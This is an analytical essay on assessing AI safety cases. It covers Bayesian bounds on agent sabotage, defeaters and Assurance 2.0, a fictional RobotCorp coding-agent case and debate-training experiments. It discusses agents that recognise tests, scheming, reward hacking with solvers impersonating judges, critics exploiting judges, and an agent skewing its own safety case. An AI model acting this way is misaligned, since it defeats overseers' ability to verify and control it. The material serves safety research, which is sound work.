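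An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a credence for every possible failure rate. A conservative one asks the assessor for only one or two credences and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor has a doubt of x about the claim that a system fails on at most a fraction y of its tasks. In the worst case, a system for which the claim is false fails every time. The chance of failure on the next task is then at most

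x + (1 − x)y.

Suppose an agent never sabotages a task if a certain assumption is true, and the developer is 90% sure of the assumption. The chance that the assumption is false (x) is 10%, and the chance of sabotage if it is true (y) is zero, so the chance of sabotage on the next task is at most 10%.

The agent now completes 1,000 test tasks without any sabotage. An agent that always committed sabotage would have failed, which rules out that worst case. The worst remaining case is an agent that commits sabotage about once in a thousand tasks, so the bound drops from 10% to about 0.004%.

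That is a large improvement for one task. But suppose the developer plans to use the agent for a million tasks and wants to know the chance of at least one act of sabotage. The worst case is now an agent that commits sabotage about once in 140,000 tasks, which would almost certainly pass the tests and do harm later. The bound for the whole deployment is 9.9%, so a thousand clean tests have barely reduced the original doubt. If a single act could be catastrophic, the relevant bound is the one for the whole deployment.

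Both figures assume that the test results are independent and that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to build doubt about independence into the bound. Its example of a nuclear plant's protection system shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because faulty software may be very likely to pass a long series of tests. In the extreme case, an agent that can recognise a test would pass every time whether or not the assumption held, so the developer's doubt would stay at 10% for the next task.

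### The dispute over numbers

Many safety engineers distrust all such calculations. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with an example whose answer looked sensible. By changing the examples, Graydon and Holloway got every method to produce an implausible answer.

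Suppose a formula averages the confidence in each part of an argument, and a machine has ten hazards. The designers have dealt with nine of them, at 99% confidence each, and have ignored the tenth, which counts as 0%. The average is 89%, which seems fairly good even though the machine may well kill someone.

Multiplying the probabilities avoids that error but creates others. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried two formulas on part of a published argument about cyberattacks. The claim was that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It depended on three smaller claims, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model, and on four statements linking the parts. With illustrative credences of 60%, 90% and 80% for the smaller claims, and further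 doubts about the links, multiplying everything gave 20%. Adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

To reach 95% with either formula, each of the seven components would have needed a credence of about 99.3%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, and the seven components were only a small part of the full argument. The second formula is the safer choice because it gives a valid minimum however the claims depend on one another, although they write that it assumes independence. The 50% in the debate example also came from this formula.

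Both formulas give a lower confidence when an author writes down a previously unstated assumption, although the argument is no weaker than before and readers now understand it better. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method includes both formulas, let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce. They suggest getting the credences from language models instead of a panel of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds. This would be easier to repeat, but the estimates may still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

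Bloomfield and Rushby would have assessors establish that a safety argument is logically sound before estimating probabilities. According to their *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence in the argument should depend on how many potential reasons for doubt its authors have considered and removed, and on how serious those were. Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the probability estimates mainly for less critical systems and advise caution about their absolute values.

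Some engineers count resolved doubts instead of assigning a probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that engineers have resolved nine of the ten doubts they identified. The notation doesn't imply more measurement than was done, but it also doesn't show whether the tenth doubt is trivial or fatal. A decision-maker also can't compare 9|10 with an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

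*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers AI that can outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Greenblatt starts with a prior credence that such a system is scheming and asks how much each kind of evidence should change it. If everything looked favourable, he could imagine getting down to about 3%. His target for existential risk is 0.25%, so the developer would still need evidence about 12 times more likely to appear if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. The developer could try a control argument, which aims to show that the system couldn't do serious harm even if it were scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold improvement from such an argument is infeasible without unacceptable trade-offs.

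This method separates the prior from the evidence, which makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who starts from 1% instead of 3% and accepts the same evidence ends up at about 0.08%. But two pieces of evidence can be multiplied this way only if they don't largely overlap. If the favourable signs behind the 3% appeared only because the model was being tested, a control test might be misleading for the same reason. Greenblatt expects estimates of scheming to depend heavily on people's priors.

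The objections show that a calculated confidence is not a measurement, but a developer who refuses to calculate one still has to decide whether to deploy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and come from experts' qualitative judgements. When doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to using them. A developer who deploys the system without stating a credence has acted as if the credence were high enough.

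Rough numbers are most useful when people work backwards from the decision. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, had to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming so low a figure would require a substantial argument.

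The same calculation works for the debate example. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the figure Clymer and colleagues use as an illustration, the developer would have to be 98.2% sure that all four assumptions hold, even if the chance of harm is only 5% when one fails. If the assumptions are independent and equally likely to hold, the developer would have to be 99.5% sure of each. Reviewers can argue about whether the credence that the model has not held back in training should be 70%, 80% or 90%, but they don't need to agree to see that all three are well below 99.5%.

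## Defeaters: reasons an argument might be wrong

A credence of 80% measures how strongly someone doubts an assumption, but not why. One person may say 80% because a test used the wrong model, and another because the whole method of testing seems unsound. Philosophers call a specific reason for doubt a defeater. Safety engineers have adopted the term, and some now record defeaters in the safety case, attached to the parts of the argument they cast doubt on.

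### What a defeater can attack

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. Suppose someone concludes that a vase is red because it looks red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as a receipt for a white vase. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If a red lamp is shining on the vase, looking red is no longer a reason to think the vase is red, but the lamp isn't evidence that the vase is another colour.

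For engineers, the evidence may also be faulty. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), call a defeater that attacks the evidence undermining.

All three kinds of defeater can threaten the same assumption. In the debate safety case, the developer assumes that the model did not avoid strategies that earn reward during training. The evidence for this might be the test described earlier, in which training the opponent further barely reduced a frozen debater's reward.

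| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The assumption | Another team finds a strategy that earns far more reward than the model ever got |
| Undermining | The evidence | The developer ran the test on an earlier version of the model |
| Undercutting | The inference | The opponent is a copy of the same model and may be holding back too, so the reward would barely fall either way |

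The developer can remove the undermining defeater by repeating the test on the right version, but the undercutting defeater calls for a different test. If the other team's strategy is genuine, the assumption is probably false, and the developer has to retrain the model or stop relying on the assumption.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the same three categories of defeater to safety cases that use a formal proof as evidence. By this classification, the error in the OCB2 proof was an undermining defeater, because the evidence itself was wrong. The argument from the Wi-Fi handshake proof had an undercutting defeater, because the security of real devices didn't follow from the theorem.

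### Counting the doubts removed

In 1620, Francis Bacon published the idea that people support a theory by ruling out the ways it could be false. Goodenough and his co-authors built the method now called eliminative argumentation on this idea. They list the defeaters of a claim, try to remove each one, and write their confidence as i|n, the "i out of n" notation mentioned earlier.

Their example is a medical device with a keypad. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert design review that found no ambiguities and usage logs that show no errors. They raise six doubts about this evidence:

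- The experts may have reviewed an old version of the keypad.
- The review may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The users in the trials may have been unusual.
- The conditions of use may have been unusual.

They treat the first four as removed, so their confidence is 4|6, meaning four of six doubts removed. On this view, a successful test increases confidence only by removing a specific doubt. A thousand clean tests of an AI agent might remove the doubt about whether it often misbehaves, but not the doubt about whether it can recognise a test.

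A score of 9|10 means that nine of ten doubts about a claim have been removed, not that the claim has a probability of 0.9. Suppose a developer claims that secret audits would catch any sabotage, and has removed nine of ten doubts, each of which would defeat the claim if it were justified. (The numbers are invented.) The score is 9|10 whichever doubt remains, but the probability that the claim is true depends on that doubt. If it is that the auditors might misread a rare file format, with a probability of 1%, the claim is about 99% likely to be true. If it is that the agent can read the audit key, with a probability of 60%, the claim is at most 40% likely to be true.

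The score also depends on how people divide up their doubts. The developer could raise it to 18|19 without learning anything, just by splitting each of the nine removed doubts in two. A careful reviewer who thought of five more doubts would lower it to 9|15. A developer who listed only one easy doubt and removed it would score 1|1, which is defined as total confidence.

Goodenough and colleagues say that the score i|n is not a fraction and that they care mainly about the doubts that remain. That seems right, and it suggests describing the remaining doubts to decision-makers instead of giving them the score. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks authors to record how severe each defeater is and why they included or dismissed it.

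### The standard in Assurance 2.0

Counting defeaters doesn't show when a team has done enough. In Assurance 2.0, the team may stop once the case is indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that some doubts may remain, as long as the team is confident that none of them could change the decision.

The idea comes from the theory of knowledge, where it is meant to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. The flawed 1999 safety argument for the particle collider is a real example, since its conclusion seems to have been correct anyway.

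Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, illustrate the method with a newly installed electric light. The case claims that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. A reviewer objects that all three parts may work today but fail soon. Once the reviewer attaches this objection as a defeater, the claim it challenges and the top claim both count as unsupported. The developers find that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers the doubt about the bulb but not about the switch or the wiring, so they have to rewrite the case to cover a stated period of future use.

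"Unsupported" doesn't mean false. If someone refutes one of the smaller claims, the larger claim loses its support, but it may still be true.

Developers can deal with a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, by changing the argument or the system, or by accepting it as a residual doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that the case is incomplete and doesn't support its top claim until developers have done one of these for every defeater.

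Assessors ignore residual doubts when judging whether the argument is sound, so the developers have to justify dismissing them. For each doubt, the developers combine the likelihood that dismissing it is a mistake with the worst consequences if it is. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the results into four levels.

| Level | Meaning | May it remain in a finished case? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | The doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself | No |
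| Minor | The doubt is below the threshold, but many like it might exceed it together | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in total | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are below the threshold | Yes |

For example, an automatic program checker may produce warnings that it can't settle, so people have to review them and may make mistakes. Ten such warnings might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

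### Can an open conjecture meet the standard?

On a strict reading, an argument that relies on an open conjecture can't be indefeasible. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* says that ideally no new information would make the assessors revise their opinion, and more realistically that they "cannot imagine any such information". But assessors can easily imagine a refutation of an open conjecture. This makes the standard oddly hard on conjectures, because a refutation of a precise mathematical statement is much easier to imagine than a refutation of a vague claim such as "staff will follow the procedure".

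A looser reading counts only credible doubts. Assessors could then enter the conjecture as an assumption, justify it by the long history of failed attempts to refute it, and treat it as true. ETH would probably have passed this test in September 2026, and OpenAI refuted it the next month. Rushby's standard allows for such cases because he offers it as a criterion for justification, not knowledge. But a developer using this reading has to accept that a finished case may rest on a false conjecture. Somebody also needs to watch for refutations and reopen the case when one appears.

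The alternative is to list the conjecture as a residual doubt. It then has to pass the test of risk, which is hard for a load-bearing assumption because so much depends on it. The table applies the test to two assumptions. All the figures are invented, and most come from earlier examples. The threshold for concern is a 0.1% chance of serious harm.

| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Extra chance of harm if it is false | Risk |
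|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict the generator that picks the audits, at the key length in use | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |
| The model has not avoided rewarding strategies | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The assumption about the generator could remain as a minor doubt, although a second doubt of the same size would take the total over the threshold. The assumption about training is ten times too risky, so the developer would have to cut the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, or add safeguards that cut the harm if it is false from 5% to 0.5%. The no-coincidence conjecture may be impossible to prove, since Neyman suspects the standard axioms can't settle it. A developer who relied on it might only be able to limit the harm if it is false.

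The developer could also weaken the top claim to "the system is safe if the conjecture is true". Doubts about the conjecture don't threaten this claim, so the case could meet even the strict standard. But the case would no longer show that the system is safe, and whoever approved the system would have to judge whether the conjecture is true.

Recording a load-bearing conjecture as a residual doubt seems the best of these options, because the developer then has to estimate the risk. If the developer instead treats the conjecture as true, later readers may not notice that anyone doubted it. However, the level assigned to a doubt is only as reliable as the credence it is based on.

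### Eighteen defeaters at a fictional company

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on an invented company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts who write the safety case and the decision-maker. The study's main question was how to show that decision-makers understand a safety case before they act on it.

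They began with Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do severe harm by scheming, and found defeaters they couldn't deal with. The argument also relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. So they narrowed the proposal from general use of the model to coding only, and added controls such as physically limiting the robots in ways that software can't override. Finally, they changed the decision the case had to support from deploying the model to spending money on further controls and evidence, and left deployment for later.

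Their list has 18 defeaters. One no longer applies because the team replaced the claim it attacked, and the other 17 are unresolved.

| Part of the case | Defeaters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controls on the agent | 4 | The checks on its code are enough only if they don't all fail for the same reason |
| The agent's inability to scheme | 11 | A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour |
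| The overall structure | 3 | Nobody has derived the target for the probability of harm |

In the notation of eliminative argumentation, the score is 1|18, meaning that one of 18 defeaters has been answered. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an open defeater shows where the case needs more work and doesn't mean the case will fail. That view is fair for a decision about funding. They also plan to delete the argument about inability, which would raise the score to 1|7 without answering any of that argument's eleven defeaters. The deletion is legitimate because the case would no longer rely on the argument, but it is another reason to read the list of defeaters instead of the score.

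The main claim of the case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, meaning any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of over $10 million. The paper doesn't explain where the 1 in 10,000 comes from or assess how confident anyone should be that the agent would meet it. The case assigns half of this probability to human malice and half to everything else, then divides the second half equally between mistakes and scheming. This gives scheming a limit of 1 in 40,000, which isn't based on evidence. The draft then uses the same limit for scheming through the robots' software alone, which leaves no allowance for an agent that attacks the company's own systems. The team rated the missing derivation a "moderate" defeater, which seems lenient because all the figures below the 1 in 10,000 depend on it.

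Another open entry is that working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The team rated it high and wrote that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it. If "high" corresponds to "significant" in Assurance 2.0, RobotCorp can't accept this as a residual doubt and would have to limit the harm or not deploy the agent.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the March 2026 critique by Feakins and colleagues, raises a broader problem with safety cases that only defend a finished system. Aircraft engines, they write, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A list of defeaters could easily become part of this if a team draws it up just before release, when the design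 is hard to change. The RobotCorp trial is a partial answer, since its defeaters led to changes in both the system and the decision, but RobotCorp is fictional, and plans are much harder to change in a real company.

### Language models as critics

Finding defeaters takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have asked language models to do it. *CoDefeater* (2024) reports that models found both known and unforeseen defeaters in two case studies. Judging whether such defeaters are any good is harder than generating them.

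Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 defeaters that a model had written for two industrial safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. One defeater for the collider was that the argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. One for the car was that the effectiveness of its "black box" radar and machine learning was uncertain, but an expert marked this defeater as too generic.

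Two safety experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Rohlinger and his co-authors measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 and was lowest for the reasons given in the cruise control case. Each expert gave at least two-thirds of those reasons the top score, but they agreed on only 42 of 75, about as many as expected by chance.

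The researchers then trained a program on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.84. The program makes grading faster and more consistent, but it learned to imitate the experts only where they agreed, presumably on the easier cases. Neither set of scores shows whether a defeater reveals a real flaw.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report Patrick Graydon's objection that studies of this kind redefine defeaters as hazards or failure conditions. "The radar might fail in heavy rain" describes a hazard, a way for the system to go wrong, whereas "the argument never shows that the tests included heavy rain" describes a flaw in the reasoning. Both are worth knowing, but a safety case should already rest on a proper hazard analysis, and Graydon doubts that a generic search for defeaters can replace one.

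These defeaters date from 2024, so they are poor evidence of what current models can find. AI has since produced far more impressive defeaters in mathematics. The refutations of ETH and the 3SUM conjecture were rebutting defeaters of assumptions that experts had trusted for decades, and they didn't need a panel to score them because other people and programs could check the proofs. There is no comparable check for an assumption such as "judges make few systematic errors", so a model might produce hundreds of plausible objections that the developer would then have to sort.

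A model may also be a biased critic of its own safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list the risk that the agent could shape the case by leaving out hazards or making defeaters look less serious. The developer should at least use a different model to look for defeaters.

### Defeaters that nobody imagines

A team can record only the defeaters it thinks of, and the designers of Castle Bravo and the modellers of the Wi-Fi handshake each missed the one that mattered. Rushby's realistic version of the standard strengthens this objection, because a team that thinks of fewer defeaters will find the standard easier to meet.

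Goodenough and colleagues admit that people can always raise further doubts, and that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that every safety case has this limitation, and that their method at least lets others see where a case's authors stopped. This is true, but reviewers still have to think of the further doubts themselves.

One remedy is to make the search depend less on imagination. Engineers look for hazards by applying a fixed list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "late", to each part of a design, and reviewers can do the same to each claim in an argument. When RobotCorp's team compared its case with British government guidance on human insiders who betray their employers, they noticed that they hadn't considered an AI that manipulates employees, or one that helps an outsider get into the company's systems. They had already brainstormed defeaters, so the guidance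 seems to have supplied ideas that the brainstorming missed. The method also treats a decision-maker's vague unease about a case as a reason to search further. If the unease remains after an investigation, it goes on the list as a defeater.

Independent reviewers bring different experience and have less reason to want the case to succeed. If two of them work separately, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters both missed. Suppose one finds 12 defeaters and the other finds 10. If 6 are on both lists, the second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, which suggests that the second found about half of all the defeaters there are. The total is then about (12 × 10)/6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are missing. If only 2 are on both lists, the same formula gives a total of about 60, with 40 missing. Biologists estimate fish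 populations this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many bugs an inspection missed.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers are independent and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. In practice some are much harder than others, and people with the same training tend to miss the same ones, so the true number is probably higher.

Evaluators can lose some of their independence by reading the developers' defeaters first. Engineers disagree about whether evaluators should see them at all. Natarajan Shankar, a colleague of Rushby's, says that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Bloomfield and colleagues note that evaluators may want to know which objections the developers considered, and their software can show or hide these objections. A sensible compromise is for evaluators to write their own list before reading the developers'.

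An opponent has a stronger incentive than a neutral reviewer to find a fatal flaw in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regators read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, reviewed risk cases and rejected them. But they point out that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weaker evidence against using both.

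Opponents may raise so many minor objections that developers dismiss a serious one along with the rest. *Defeater Cards* proposes requiring a written reason for each dismissal, which would let a later reader check whether it was justified. Opponents would also need access to the system and its test results, because someone who has seen only the published argument can't find a defeater such as an audit key stored in a log file.

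## Testing an assumption by trying to break it

A developer can use a list of defeaters to decide what to test, but many tests would give the same result whether or not the assumption was true. In a stress test, researchers try to break an assumption in a way that would probably succeed if the assumption were false. Cryptographers have relied on stress tests for decades, and researchers have recently begun to test the assumptions behind debate this way.

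### What a failed attempt is worth

Suppose a developer has a credence of p in an assumption, and an attempt to break it has a chance d of finding a flaw if there is one. If the assumption is true, the attempt is bound to fail. If it is false, the attempt fails with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, the credence after a failed attempt is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose, for illustration, that we are 80% confident in an assumption, and let d be the chance that an attempt to break it would succeed if it were false. A failed attempt raises our confidence to about 85% if d is 0.3 and about 98% if d is 0.9. If d is zero, our confidence stays at 80%, however much effort the attempt took.

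Usually nobody knows d, because it depends on how hard the undiscovered flaws are to find. Testers can estimate it roughly by having a colleague plant flaws for them to find. If they find 18 of 20, d is about 0.9 for flaws of that sort, but somebody had already thought of those flaws. The attackers' skill is also a poor guide to d, as theorists showed when they missed a short refutation of ETH.

Repeating an attempt helps only if the new attackers might find what the earlier ones missed. Suppose ten teams try, each with a 30% chance of finding the flaw if there is one (d = 0.3). If their chances are independent, ten failures raise credence in the assumption from 80% to 99.3%. If they all use the same methods, so that either every team would find the flaw or none would, ten failures are no more evidence than one, and credence rises only to 85%.

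### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In N-version programming, engineers run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. Predictions of the vote's reliability have often assumed that separately written programs fail independently. In two early experiments, the researchers counted the versions as correct whenever their outputs agreed. They would have missed any mistake that both versions shared, so d was close to zero for the flaw that mattered.

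Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a much better test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the versions failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail together in about 126 cases. Two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight versions failed.

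The programmers had misunderstood the same things. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Some faults appeared in versions from both universities.

Voting still helped. Their counts imply that a vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about 19 times less often than a single average version. If failures had been independent, it would have failed about 650 times less often. An engineer who assumed independence would have had a better system but greatly overestimated its reliability.

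Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too casually. They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the UCLA team had never tested independence. The team had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. The reply also pointed out that Avizienis had claimed only a "low probability" of similar errors, without a number, so no experiment could refute him. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA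 result strongly supports it.

An experiment can refute independence more easily than it can establish it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

The same problem affects testers. According to Knight and Leveson, a later study by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind shared failures. One likely reason is that test designers misunderstand the same points as programmers. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived experiments with many versions of a program. Copies of one model are probably less diverse than students at two universities, whether they write the programs or test them.

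### Does debate training reward correct answers?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A model solved each problem, the same model in a second role criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged. The researchers left the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only to check whether the debaters were fooling the judge.

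Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern called reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Preventing the later decline is more useful than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

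This success depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar problem in a smaller experiment. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The solver's accuracy rose anyway, though each protocol was run only once. The claim that correct answers win debates is therefore separate from the claim that debate training makes answers more accurate. The debate safety case needs the second claim, but its proof relies on honesty earning more reward.

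Kenton and colleagues also planted a flaw by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test and leave tests on models that have learned misaligned behaviour for later work.

Another of their experiments gives evidence on whether training reaches an equilibrium. They matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, and neither showed clear improvement after about 40% of the training. But when they trained the critic on the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, although it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge was probably the obstacle, but the result shows that rewards can level off before a model is doing all it can.

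It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* imitated training by sampling many solutions and favouring those the judge rated highest. On two of three sets of tasks, adding a critic reduced the solver's tendency to fool the judge, but optimising the critic as well made no clear difference. In Kenton's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main analysis and suggests that it may not have optimised the solver hard enough for the critic's training to matter.

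### Do obfuscated arguments arise?

Those experiments used short exchanges between a solver and a critic, but obfuscated arguments are mainly a problem when debaters keep breaking claims into subclaims, as they do in the safety case. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider obfuscated arguments a likely result of training in some settings, since they arose naturally in the 2020 experiments.

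Guan and Hou tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages of text. Their models had one to eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The smallest prover barely changed during training, and in a sample debate the subclaims had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the theory and that they didn't measure obfuscation. They also say that the failure was structural and not a matter of scale, but their results can't establish that, because models this weak might have failed under any protocol. A failed training attempt is evidence against a method only if the attempt would probably have succeeded had the method been sound.

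A more informative test would be to hide known flaws deep inside long arguments and measure whether trained debaters find them or learn to hide flaws of their own. Guan and Hou recommend running tests like this once simpler training works.

The main theorem in the first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not among the original authors, found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

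### How reliable are the judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on 507 people's judgments about little-known technologies such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't rise when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

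The judges were still wrong 42% of the time after reading the debate, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which made the task harder. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% had a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of an effect. Groups of judges did better when their votes were weighted, reaching 65.3%.

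AI judges had mixed results, and neither AI nor human judges are consistently better. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models started with much higher scores than the people did, so they had less room to improve. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned personas scored 78.5% on claims about COVID-19, while human judges scored 70.1%.

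*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Debate helped in three of the five model pairs tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A developer could measure both conditions before relying on debate. However, five pairs is a small sample, and the two models in each pair came from the same family. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* suggested that a critic and judge from the same family might miss the same errors, and the researchers replied that this was probably right.

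The assumption that judges make few systematic errors has done worst in tests. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 judges sided with the debater whose case contained a cognitive bias. Of the 13 judges whose comments alluded to the bias, 8 still chose that debater. Only 2 of the 8 judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies did so. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyse earlier work that seemed to show a benefit from a simple form of oversight, and warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors.

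*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found some advantage for honesty, as models persuaded judges more often when they defended what they believed. But arguments against the models' own beliefs scored higher for quality in side-by-side comparisons, and judges favoured whichever debater spoke second. The questions were also subjective, so the experiment couldn't show whether true answers tend to win debates.

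### Tests of heuristic explanations

ARC's conjectures have had weaker tests. If inexplicable circuits tend to be large, ARC's check of small zero-avoiding circuits was unlikely to find one even if the conjecture is false, so the result should raise anyone's credence only slightly.

The matching sampling principle is easier to test, because researchers can run a small network on every possible input and find its true average behaviour. They can then compare ARC's estimate with one from random sampling. So far, ARC's algorithm has outperformed random sampling only for networks with random weights.

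A harder test would be to plant a rare behaviour in a trained network. Suppose the network takes 30 bits of input, which allows about a billion inputs, and misbehaves on ten of them. A million random samples would have only about a 1% chance of including one of the ten, while checking every input would find them all. The estimator would have to predict the rate of misbehaviour from the weights. Failure would refute only that estimator, since the principle is that *some* method works. ARC is probably not ready for this test, because its work on trained networks is at an early stage.

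### From weak models to strong ones

Faults in the rules of a debate are likely to carry over to stronger models, because a more capable critic would have the same incentives and more skill in acting on them. In the experiment with harsh critiques, the critic earned reward only by getting solutions rejected, and it always had the last word. The harsh critiques appeared with both a weak judge and a stronger one, though more slowly with the stronger one.

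Successes carry over less reliably. Kenton's judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and the solver about 75%, so the gap between them was small. They also had similar designs and training, unlike a human judge and a superhuman AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges' success in debate rose with their general capability. Elasky and colleagues add that all four kinds of oversight in that study worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

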